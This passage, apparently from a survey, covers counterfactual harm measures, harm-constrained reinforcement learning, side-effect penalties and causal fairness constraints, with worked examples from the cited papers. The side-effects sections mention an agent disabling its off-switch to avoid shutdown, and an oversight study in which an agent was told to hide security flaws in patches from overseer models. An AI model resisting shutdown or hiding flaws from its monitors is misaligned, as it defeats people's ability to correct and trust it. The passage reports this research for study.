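Sawant and Stensrud raise a different objection, which applies even if the counterfactuals are known. In their hypothetical example, a patient has latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active. They number the six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects) and use these numbers as utilities.

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Expected utility |
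|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), probability 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), probability 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), probability 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), probability 1/2 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), probability 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), probability 1/6 | 3.5 |

All three options have the same expected utility, so none does interventionist harm compared with another. Sawant and Stensrud then compare the options in pairs by counting how many patients would do better or worse under one than under the other. The trial results again give only ranges for these counts.

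| Change of treatment | Patients better off | Patients worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong antibiotics | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| From none to weak antibiotics | 17% to 33% | 67% to 83% |

A doctor might change treatment whenever the change would help at least as many patients as it harms. Under this rule, the doctor would switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But most patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so the doctor would then stop treatment. The ranking is circular except in an extreme case where benefits and harms are equally common. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

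They trace the circle to counting harms and benefits without regard to their size. Escaping death counts as one benefit, and so does escaping the side effects of a cure. With only two possible outcomes, all benefits are the same size and the problem disappears. Weighting harms more heavily than benefits does not solve it, because a large harm and a small one still count equally.

This objection does not apply to the measure of Richens and colleagues, which weighs harm by size and compares every option with one fixed default. Suppose that the default is no treatment and that each patient's outcomes under the three options are independent. Strong antibiotics then make 42% of patients worse off by 2 units each, for an expected harm of 0.83. Weak antibiotics make 69% worse off by 1 unit each, for an expected harm of 0.69. No treatment has an expected harm of 0. Subtracting λ times the expected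 harm from 3.5 gives each option a single score, and a ranking by single scores cannot be circular.

The doctor's choices still do not form a circle if the default changes each time the doctor adopts a new treatment. A harm-averse doctor changes treatment only if the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the expected harm. Every change that harms anyone must therefore raise expected utility, so a series of such changes cannot lead back to the original treatment. Although Sawant and Stensrud cite Richens and colleagues among the users of counterfactual harm, their example is an argument against counting harmed patients, not against measuring how much each patient loses.

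Measuring the size of a harm requires numerical utilities, and the ranking of treatments depends on which utilities are used. Sawant and Stensrud show that with utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics are best on average and no treatment is worst. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking of treatments is reversed, even though both scales keep the agreed order of the outcomes. Interventionist harm depends on the choice of scale in the same way.

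Counterfactual harm also depends on which option is the default. With the original utilities, no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics have the same expected utility. The default causes no counterfactual harm because harm is measured against it, so whichever option is the default becomes the best choice under any positive harm aversion.

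## Constraints measured against a default course of action

A limit on safety violations can be impossible to meet. A truck that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop will hit the wall whatever its controller does. If the designer enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, every such collision increases the penalty for violations, even though no policy could have avoided it. The penalty can then grow without bound and destabilise training.

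The designer could instead start every training run in the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can stay safe. But the controller would then get little practice near the edge of the kernel, where mistakes are most dangerous, and outside forces could still push it outside. Another solution is to count only the violations that a default course of action would have avoided.

### Violations that braking would have prevented

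Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, turned counterfactual harm into a constraint of this kind. They assume that the designer has a default policy μ, such as braking as hard as possible. Let G(π) be the severity of the worst violation in the rest of a run under the learned policy π, with later violations discounted, and let G(μ) be the same quantity under the default. Zero or a negative value means that the run stays safe. The ordinary limit is E[G(π)] ≤ 0, and they consider three replacements:

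- on average over all runs, E[G(π)] ≤ E[max(0, G(μ))];
- from each state the agent visits, E[G(π)] ≤ max(0, E[G(μ)]);
- from each state and under the same chance events, E[max(0, G(π) − max(0, G(μ)))] = 0.

The first rule allows a policy to offset collisions it causes by making unavoidable ones less severe. The second rule prevents this but still averages over chance outcomes. Suppose a road is equally likely to be dry or icy. Braking prevents a collision on a dry road but leads to one of severity 4 on ice, while a learned manoeuvre leads to one of severity 2 on either. Both average 2, so the second rule allows the manoeuvre. The third does not, because on a dry road the manoeuvre causes a collision that braking would have prevented. The manoeuvre's expected harm is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

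Training with the third rule repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record the states and the noise.
2. From each recorded state, run the default policy for a few steps with the same noise, and use a learned estimate for what would happen after that.
3. Subtract the default's worst violation from the learned policy's, and count any negative result as zero. This is the harm.
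4. Update the policy to increase reward minus the multiplier times the harm, and raise the multiplier while harm remains.

The noise is known in the simulator, so there is no need to infer it or make untestable assumptions about it. Those assumptions would be necessary if the method learned from records of real driving.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the rules on a rover that drives along a U-shaped track with uncertain friction and on a truck that parks a trailer. Both defaults brake as hard as possible, and the rover's also steers towards the middle of the track. The table shows how often some of the trained policies reached the goal safely from starts the default could handle, and how often they did harm.

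| Training constraint | Rover, success | Rover, harm | Trailer, success | Trailer, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit, trained from safe starts | 92% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Average over all runs | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| Expected severity from each state | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Size of harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

Constraints on harm gave the best results on both tasks, though a different version was best on each. None reduced harm to the required level of zero. On the trailer task, zero harm can require braking with exactly the maximum force, which is hard for a policy that varies its actions at random. The extra simulation added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer.

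The trained policies also avoided some collisions that braking would not have prevented. In those situations, a collision no more severe than the one under braking would not have violated the constraint, even if the truck could have steered clear.

### Harm estimated from records

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to existing records, such as those of patients. They subtract a penalty from the outcome of each action a:

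outcome − β × Pr(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

Y(a) is the outcome under action a, a′ is the reference action and x is the patient's state. The probability is the harm rate, the share of patients in state x who would do worse under a than under a′. In the paper's invented example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would. Using surgery only at the first point lowers the total to 29 and the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

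The harm rate depends on the correlation between the two outcomes, which the method has to assume. Suppose surgery scores 2 points higher than medication on average and both outcomes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2. With a correlation of 0.9, surgery harms about 1% of patients. With a correlation of 0 it harms 24%, and with −0.9 it harms 30%. The records fit all three correlations equally well. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of correlations to see how much the harm rate changes.

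Their harm rate also compares only the immediate outcomes at each step. If surgery makes a patient worse off a month later, this can lower the policy's expected return but does not count as harm. Vaskov and colleagues, by contrast, compare everything that follows.

### An expert's own answers as the default

The default can also be the decision an expert would make unaided. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that shorten the list of answers from which an expert may choose. For example, a classifier might reduce 16 possible labels for an image to the three most likely, and the expert must pick one of them. This often makes experts more accurate, but if the short list omits the correct label, an expert who would have been right alone will be wrong.

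Straitouri and colleagues define harm as the share of cases in which the expert answers correctly alone but would answer incorrectly with the system. Because the expert's unaided answer is observed, the designer can study the harm before anyone uses the system. A threshold controls how short the lists are, and the designer aims to keep the harm below a limit α.

The records do not show what the expert would have chosen from a short list, so the method assumes counterfactual monotonicity, which means that an expert who would pick the correct label from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the expert is right without the system and the list omits the correct label, and a designer can count those cases. The assumption fails if, for instance, a doctor who would have recognised a disease doubts the diagnosis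 after seeing it next to one similar alternative.

No experiment can check this assumption for individual cases. Under a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, shortening a list that still contains the correct label does not lower the expert's chance of success. Experiments can test the weaker assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm. If it holds and the correct label is on the list, experts who use the system are wrong no more often than experts without it, so the harm in those cases cannot exceed the unaided error rate.

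Suppose an expert working alone is right in 770 of 1,000 cases, and the list omits the correct label in 20 of those 770 and in 20 of the other 230. The harm is 2% under the stronger assumption but could be anywhere from 2% to 23% under the weaker one, because the expert working alone is wrong in 210 cases where the list contains the correct label. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the range is often wide.

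To keep harm below the limit under the stronger assumption, the designer takes n recorded cases and counts the number k in which the expert was right and the list would have omitted the correct label. The designer then chooses the shortest lists for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9. With fewer than 99 cases, no shortening passes at that limit, even if k is 0. The guarantee applies to the average over new cases and over possible samples of records, and it assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones.

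The tests used noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset contained 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another contained 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using short lists. The procedure usually kept harm below the limit, often well below it. Every system that shortened the lists did some harm, and the systems that made people most accurate exceeded a limit of 1%. The harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, so the tests support the statistical procedure but not that assumption.

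### Penalties on side effects

All these methods need someone to say in advance what counts as a violation or a bad outcome. Research on side effects tries to do without such a list. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody thought to mention vases. A ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, since a robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, which a sufficiently valuable task can outweigh:

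reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the state under the default, and d measures how far apart they are. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

The sum runs over all states x, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can certainly reach x from s and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach. If the agent could have reached all 100 states under the default but can now reach only 80 of them, d is 0.2. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. A simpler penalty for making the default state unreachable would be the same in both cases.

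In *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), the measure is instead the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. The method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses the following penalty:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies the result by λ, and maximises its reward minus that amount. If it could expect a reward of 8 for each of two goals after doing nothing, and rewards of 10 and 6 after acting, the penalty is |10 − 8| + |6 − 8| = 4, or 0.25 after division by 16.

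AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals, because a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to prevent its own shutdown. If its designers are about to switch it off, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

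### A vase on a conveyor belt

Both measures need a default, and the choice of default matters a lot, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. A vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and a robot earns a reward for taking it off. The designer wants the robot to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

Suppose the reward is 50, and the penalty subtracts 4 each time it counts a difference between a whole vase and a broken one. It subtracts nothing for smaller differences. If the robot does nothing, the vase is broken for the last 15 steps. If the robot takes the vase off and then puts it back, the vase breaks 3 steps later. The robot's total is then as follows.

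| Default | Do nothing | Take the vase off | Take it off and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | −60 | 50 | 2 |
| Never having acted | 0 | −10 | 38 |
| Not acting at this step | 0 | 46 | 42 |

If the default is never having acted, the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back, letting it break. The vase would have broken without the robot, so every step with a whole vase counts as a side effect, and putting it back cancels the measured effect. This is called offsetting. In grid-world tests by Krakovna and colleagues, most penalties with this default led to offsetting. The exceptions penalised only irreversible losses, and rescuing a vase does not cause one.

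The starting state works as the default here, but it fails when the world should change without the robot. In another test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi, so a robot with this default takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it.

The third default compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it counts each effect once, when the action occurs. But the comparison has to include later steps, because some effects are delayed. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem with the off-switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch one step early is only 1 if the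 comparison covers a single step, but 250 if it includes the shutdown that would have followed. Both they and Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grid worlds, using randomly generated goals. With the third default, penalties on both gains and losses, and a nine-step look-ahead, the agent avoided the side effect in all five. Changing any one of these choices made it fail at least one test. These results are good evidence for each choice, but the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its surroundings.

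### What other people can still do

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself could still do, which may differ from what matters to others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead add the expected future returns of the people who use the environment next. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

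Each V is a possible account of how well others would do from that state, P(V) is its probability, and α₂ is the weight the agent gives to others' outcomes. Another weight, α₁, multiplies the agent's own reward.

In one kitchen test, cooking with peanuts leaves traces. An agent that considered only its own future use of the kitchen took one step to clean it, but the next cook had an allergy and could not use the kitchen. The agent that considered the next cook took two steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that planned for its own return put the salt on a high shelf, so the next cook, who was shorter, needed an extra step.

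The extra reward isn't measured against a default, so it also encourages help that nobody asked for. In a test where agents collect materials to build boxes, a moderate α₂ made the first agent return a key that the second one needed. With a much higher α₂, it carried materials for the second agent even though this lowered their average reward. To discourage damage without rewarding help, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. This makes the starting state a default, which works less well when the world changes.

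The approach also requires the designer to know what other people value and to weigh one person's returns against another's. In a test with a garden, an agent that gave heavy weight to the owner's returns took a penalty of 50 to build a fence, and the fence forced a third person to take a longer route.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents raise the same problem when they edit shared files or send messages. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for such effects when evaluating these agents. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls by their reversibility. An action with an exact inverse gets full credit, one that a later action can only partly compensate for loses credit in proportion to the loss, and one that affects the outside world gets zero.

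Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP by replacing the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own score, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, λ rises if the action caused a violation and otherwise falls slightly, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations stays at or below a chosen target, even if an adversary picks the situations. The proof assumes that the default never causes a violation, that the overseers can tell every other action apart from it, and that someone detects each violation.

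The method was tested on 300 software problems. For each, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch was the default.

| Choice of patch | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
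| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers recognised the flaws. Choosing the most thorough patch for a random 9% of problems, and the default for the rest, would also produce 5% flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of the problems. Using the overseers solved two to three more problems out of 300 than this random choice would, a difference of less than one percentage point.

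A second test used text-based adventure games, where sometimes every available action breaks an ethical rule. Overman and Bayati therefore subtract the lowest number of violations any available action would cause from the chosen action's total, so only avoidable violations count, as in the truck example. In one game, with a target violation rate of 10%, the penalty reduced the rate from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward from 54 to 49. They acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

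Penalties can also reduce useful cooperation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours lowered the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback about the later effects of their changes seemed to help agents grant favours more safely.

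### How to choose the default

Inaction is a natural default when an agent enters a situation that would be fine without it. The third rule for the vase has remained in use for this reason, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025). Inaction is a poor default when the agent is already in control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing. Under this default, spilling the passengers' coffee would not count as a side effect, because the coffee would have been lost in the crash anyway.

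A trusted policy, such as following the road or braking, avoids this problem, but someone has to design it for each task. The constraint doesn't count harm that the trusted policy would also cause, so a better trusted policy makes the constraint stricter. If the truck's default could steer around obstacles as well as brake, the constraint would count more collisions as avoidable.

Usual practice is often the easiest default to defend, because people already accept it and records show how well it works. But measuring harm against it ignores existing failings. If doctors routinely miss a disease, a system that misses it in the same patients does no harm by this standard. The designer can add a separate limit on the total number of errors, but that limit may again be impossible to meet.

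A default based on usual practice shifts as that practice changes. Suppose a hospital requires each new policy to harm at most 1% of patients compared with the policy it replaces. After ten replacements, up to 10% of patients could be worse off than under the original policy, although every change passed the test. Keeping the original policy as the default would prevent this decline, but as medicine improved, the test would allow more and more harm that current practice could avoid.

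## Fairness requirements as constraints on a policy

Fairness requirements compare people or groups with one another, not with a default, so they also cover discrimination that is already part of current practice. They limit how much a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, influences decisions or their results.

### Three requirements on one diagram

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain the main requirements with a simplified model of college admissions. The committee sees only an applicant's race and test score, and race can influence its decision by three routes:

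- race → educational opportunities → preparation for college → test score → decision;
- race → educational opportunities → test score → decision, for example because some schools coach pupils for the test;
- race → decision.

Group fairness compares rates between groups. One version, demographic parity, requires the college to admit the same share of each group. Another, counterfactual equalised odds, requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 in one group and 40 in the other would graduate if admitted. If the college admits exactly those who would graduate, it satisfies counterfactual equalised odds but not demographic parity.

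Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant with the same applicant in an imagined world where their race is different, along with everything their race has influenced:

E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

D is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, X is the applicant's actual race and score, and D(a′) is the decision they would have received if their race had been a′.

Path-specific fairness changes race only along chosen causal routes, and the influence of race along those routes is called a path-specific effect. An admissions committee might accept preparation as a legitimate reason for admission but object to the influence of coaching. It would then rule out any effect of race on admission that is direct or runs through coaching, but allow the effect that runs through preparation.

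Suppose that belonging to the advantaged group would add 10 points to anyone's score through preparation and 5 through coaching. An applicant from the other group scores 60.

| Requirement | Score of the advantaged applicant who must have the same chance |
|---|---|
| Ignore race (fairness through unawareness) | 60 |
| Path-specific fairness, with preparation allowed | 65 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 75 |

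A single cut-off for everyone satisfies only the first row. The college could satisfy counterfactual fairness by requiring 75 points from the advantaged group and 60 from the other, which means taking race into account explicitly.

### Learning from a corrected distribution

A fairness requirement can apply to a decision or to its result. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, illustrate both with a child-abuse hotline. The hotline decides whether to send a caseworker, and one possible result is that the authorities separate a child from their family. In the example, race must not directly affect the decision, though race may be associated with circumstances that predict abuse. Race must also not affect separations, either directly or through the hotline's decision. Nabi and colleagues leave it to policymakers, legal experts and the public to choose which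 routes of influence to forbid.

The hotline's records may reflect past discrimination, and a new policy may add more. Nabi and colleagues therefore learn the policy in a "fair world", a corrected version of the distribution behind the records:

1. Draw the causal diagram and choose the forbidden routes.
2. Express the path-specific effect along those routes in terms of probabilities that the records can supply.
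3. Fit a model that makes the records as likely as possible while keeping the forbidden effects close to zero.
4. Find the policy with the best expected result in that model.

A new family's circumstances come from the real world, so a policy learned in the fair world cannot use them directly. The method instead averages over the values those circumstances might have had in the fair world, which discards information. Nabi and colleagues describe translating new cases directly as a difficult open problem.

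They tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases, in which the existing decisions had an average value of 3.48. Three ways of learning a policy for a single decision reached averages of 5.26 to 5.72 without the fairness correction and 5.24 to 5.63 with it. The correction lowered the average for each by 0.4% to 3.3%.

Nabi and colleagues also claim that any policy satisfies the constraints once the distribution is corrected. This can't be true of the direct path from race to the decision, because a policy of sending a caseworker only to families of one race depends directly on race whatever the distribution. In one of their searches, the best "fair" policy still used the sensitive attribute as an input. Correcting the records deals with past discrimination, but the policy itself also needs a constraint.

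### Writing the requirement as a limit on cost

Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, make a related objection, that a policy can be fair in the corrected distribution and unfair in the real one. They write the requirement as a constraint in a CMDP and look for the best policy in the actual environment. Their framework represents a fairness principle with one or more of three components:

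- The utility component combines the rewards of several people into one number. For the maximin principle, which favours the worst-off person, this number is the smallest reward.
- The non-causal component limits a quantity that the designer can measure from the policy's results, such as the difference between two people's rewards in proportion to their contributions.
- The causal component limits a path-specific effect.

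The effect in the causal component is:

E[Y with the attribute changed along the chosen routes | o] − E[Y with the attribute unchanged | o]

Y is the decision in what Balakrishnan and colleagues call procedural fairness, and the result in outcome fairness. The symbol o stands for what the designer takes as known about the person. The constraint protects individuals if o includes their other characteristics, and concerns group averages if o is empty.

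Their main example is a fictitious government that decides whether to subsidise people's health care. It knows each person's gender, health and employment status, and its reward is the person's benefit minus the government's expense. Subsidies for women cost more, and gender also influences health. Without a fairness constraint, the learned policy almost always subsidised men and never subsidised women. The table gives the results under five principles.

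| Principle | Effect of gender that must be small | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Group procedural | on the average decision | deny everyone |
| Path-specific procedural | on the decision, by the direct route only | deny everyone |
| Individual procedural | on the decision, given health and employment | conflicting accounts in the paper |
| Individual outcome | on the benefit, given health and employment | deny everyone |
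| Group outcome | on the average benefit | subsidise women more often than men |

Denying everyone a subsidy makes the decision independent of gender. It also satisfies individual outcome fairness because, once a person's health and employment are known, gender can affect their benefit only through the decision. It does not satisfy group outcome fairness, because gender influences health and men and women would therefore still have different average benefits. To meet that requirement, the policy had to treat men and women differently, which raised spending and reduced the total reward by about 20%.

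That figure is hard to interpret because the formulas printed in the paper do not lead to these policies. For a man whose health and employment are both coded 0, a subsidy gives a benefit of 8 at a cost of 12, for a reward of −4, while refusing it gives a benefit of 6 at no cost. Under the printed formulas, refusing is at least as good in every case, so even an unconstrained government would have no reason to subsidise anyone. The program may have used other values, but whatever the values, a policy of refusing everyone satisfies a requirement for equal decisions.

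Balakrishnan and colleagues trained these policies with constrained policy optimisation, which assumes that the cost of a step does not depend on the policy. This holds for a collision, which has the same cost under any policy, but not for a disparity, which is a property of the whole policy. Subsidising one more woman narrows the gap if the policy favours men and widens it if the policy favours women. The solver performed well in their studies, but they caution that it may not elsewhere and suggest developing one for policy-dependent costs.

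One version has ten steps and two people, and limits the difference in their benefits to 4. A limit on every step kept the difference below 4, while a limit on the average let it go higher at some steps. The average can also be small when the differences are large, because the formula lets opposite differences cancel. If one person is ahead by 10 for five steps and behind by 10 for the other five, the average difference is zero.

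Both research groups also used data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. They treated its score as a decision to detain or release the defendant before trial. In the version by Balakrishnan and colleagues, detention has a reward of −1. Release has a reward of 1 if the defendant does not reoffend and −θ if they do. Release therefore has the higher expected reward when the probability of reoffending is below 2/(1 + θ), which is one third when θ is 5.

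Balakrishnan and colleagues compared limits on the total effect of race, limits on its direct effect, and a policy that ignored race. All three reduced the difference in detention rates between the two racial groups. Ignoring race reduced it most but also lost the most reward. Nabi and colleagues used records of 5,278 defendants and found that their fair and unfair policies were the same for some values of θ, which represents how bad it is to release a person who reoffends, and different for others. The effect of a fairness constraint therefore depends on the value of θ that someone chooses.

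### A fairness test before release

A policy can look fair in a limited set of records by chance. Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, address this with RobinHood, an algorithm that learns single-step decisions from records and applies a high-confidence test before it returns a policy. The user writes the fairness requirement as a function g that must not exceed zero. For equal opportunity in lending, this could be:

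g = |FNR for women − FNR for men| − ε

FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of applicants the bank refuses among those who would repay a loan. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable difference.

RobinHood reserves 60% of the training records for the test, which combines confidence intervals for the two rates into an upper bound on g. Suppose the intervals are 10% to 16% for women and 12% to 18% for men. The rates could then differ by as much as 8 percentage points, so the candidate passes with a tolerance of 10 points and fails with a tolerance of 5. If the candidate fails, RobinHood returns no policy.

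Metevier and colleagues proved that the probability of RobinHood returning a policy that violates the fairness requirement is no higher than a level the user sets. They tested it on loan approval, criminal recidivism and a tutoring system, the last of which included a user study. They concluded that RobinHood can return fair solutions with high probability.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper objected to the word "fair" because the paper contributes a way to make a model satisfy statistical properties. A formula in the supplement, *Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, shows why the distinction matters. Equalised odds should compare women's approval rates with men's, separately for people who would repay and people who would not. The printed formula instead compares women who would not repay with men who would, and women who would repay with men who would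 not. A bank could pass this test by approving 80% of the women who would default and 20% of those who would repay, with the two rates reversed for men. The formula is presumably a misprint, but a program that used it would certify such a policy with high confidence.

RobinHood also searches for candidates by trial and error, without using the mathematical structure of the problem. According to *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), this makes it hard to apply to large datasets with many variables.

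### A theorem about causal fairness constraints

The subsidy study suggests that a fairness constraint can leave everyone worse off. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this is the normal case for several causal definitions. In their admissions example, a college can admit only a fixed share of applicants, and a stakeholder assigns the following value to admitting an applicant with features x:

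u(x) = Pr(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0)

The target group could be one that has been underrepresented in higher education. The weight on diversity, λ, is zero or positive and differs between stakeholders.

The theorem covers any set of stakeholders who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. It also assumes that each group contains applicants worth admitting, and that no large cluster of applicants has exactly the same value. Under these conditions, for almost every distribution of applicants, if a policy satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness, then another policy with the same number of places is better for every stakeholder. This is called strong Pareto dominance. The exceptional distributions are negligible in a precise mathematical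 sense.

For equalised odds, the proof runs as follows:

1. All the stakeholders rank applicants within a group the same way, so a policy that escapes dominance must admit each group from the top down to a cut-off.
2. Equal admission rates among future graduates tie one group's cut-off to the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. At most one policy is left.
3. That policy must also admit equal shares of the applicants who would not graduate. This could happen only by coincidence, and a slight change in the distribution of applicants would end it.

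Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the best policy under each definition for 100,000 hypothetical applicants. Under counterfactual fairness, it was a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. This happens when an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. The highest chance given to any applicant has to equal the average chance of that applicant's possible counterparts in the other group, and an average can equal the maximum only if every counterpart also has the maximum chance. The same reasoning extends to all other applicants.

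A smaller example shows how a lottery can reduce the number of graduates. Suppose a college has 100 places, and strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. The target group has 40 strong and 60 weak applicants, and the other group has 60 strong and 40 weak.

| Policy | Admitted from the target group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 on average | 60 |
| 40 strong and 11 weak from the target group, 49 strong from the other | 51 | 83.4 |

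Anyone who values graduates, and does not object to diversity, prefers the second policy.

Nilforoshan and colleagues report that path-specific fairness also requires a lottery when it forbids only the coaching route. But in their worked example of that case, only the score changes, not the race the committee sees. This implies only that applicants of the same race must have equal chances, and the two groups' chances may still differ. The full lottery follows only if the race the committee sees changes too.

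An exception arises when race shifts every score by the same amount, as in the example with 5 and 15 points. Separate cut-offs can then satisfy the requirement without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely. The theorem also does not give the size of the loss, so in some cases the better policy may be only slightly better.

### Whether the stakeholders' preferences settle the matter

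The theorem covers only preferences about who gets a place and what follows from it. Someone might believe that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race, even if protecting that right means fewer students graduate. This person falls outside the theorem's class of stakeholders, so the theorem gives no reason to think them mistaken.

Even people who care only about results may not satisfy the theorem's premises. Applicants whom the college rejects can still graduate from another university. One stakeholder may want to admit the applicants most likely to graduate, while another prefers those for whom admission makes the most difference. These two would rank applicants within the same group differently, so the theorem would not cover them both.

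Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend dropping the causal constraint and including goals such as diversity in the objective. They acknowledge that this requires estimating what the decisions will achieve and agreeing on how to value those outcomes.

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, first find the policies under which neither group can gain without a loss to the other, and then use a separate measure of fairness to choose among them. Suppose a training programme raises income by $200 for each participant from a disadvantaged group and by $400 for each participant from an equally large second group. It has places for half of all the people in the two groups. Treating nobody makes the average gains equal, at zero. Treating two thirds of the disadvantaged group and one third of the other also makes them equal, at about $133 per person. Their method would choose the second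 option. It rules out treating nobody because both groups could gain from a different policy.

This method can still put a legal requirement first and then look for the best policies among the lawful ones. The theorem would still apply to many such requirements, but the better alternative would be illegal.

### What it means to change someone's race

Counterfactual and path-specific fairness depend on what would have happened if an applicant's race had been different. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that this idea is "rife with challenges" and cite the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which they trace to the statistician Paul Holland. Nobody can assign a race to an existing person, and it is unclear what the change would include. The imagined applicant might have different parents and a different neighbourhood, or the same childhood but different treatment by other people,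 and each version could have a different test score.

One answer is to study the race that a decision-maker perceives. Researchers can intervene on perceived race by changing the name on a job application or hiding a person's appearance, which gives a clear meaning to the direct route from race to the decision. This does not help with the routes through education, because a new name cannot change the applicant's schooling. These routes distinguish counterfactual fairness from simply ignoring race, so the objection is most serious for the more ambitious requirements.

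### Fairness over many steps

Fair decisions in each round do not guarantee fairness in the long run, because decisions change the people they affect. If a bank lends to equal shares of two groups but borrowers in one group default more often, the loans may lower that group's credit scores and widen the gap between the groups.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure long-term fairness by how much people's qualifications improve under a policy. Their requirement, qualification gain parity, is:

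E[total gain | do(π, s⁺)] = E[total gain | do(π, s⁻)]

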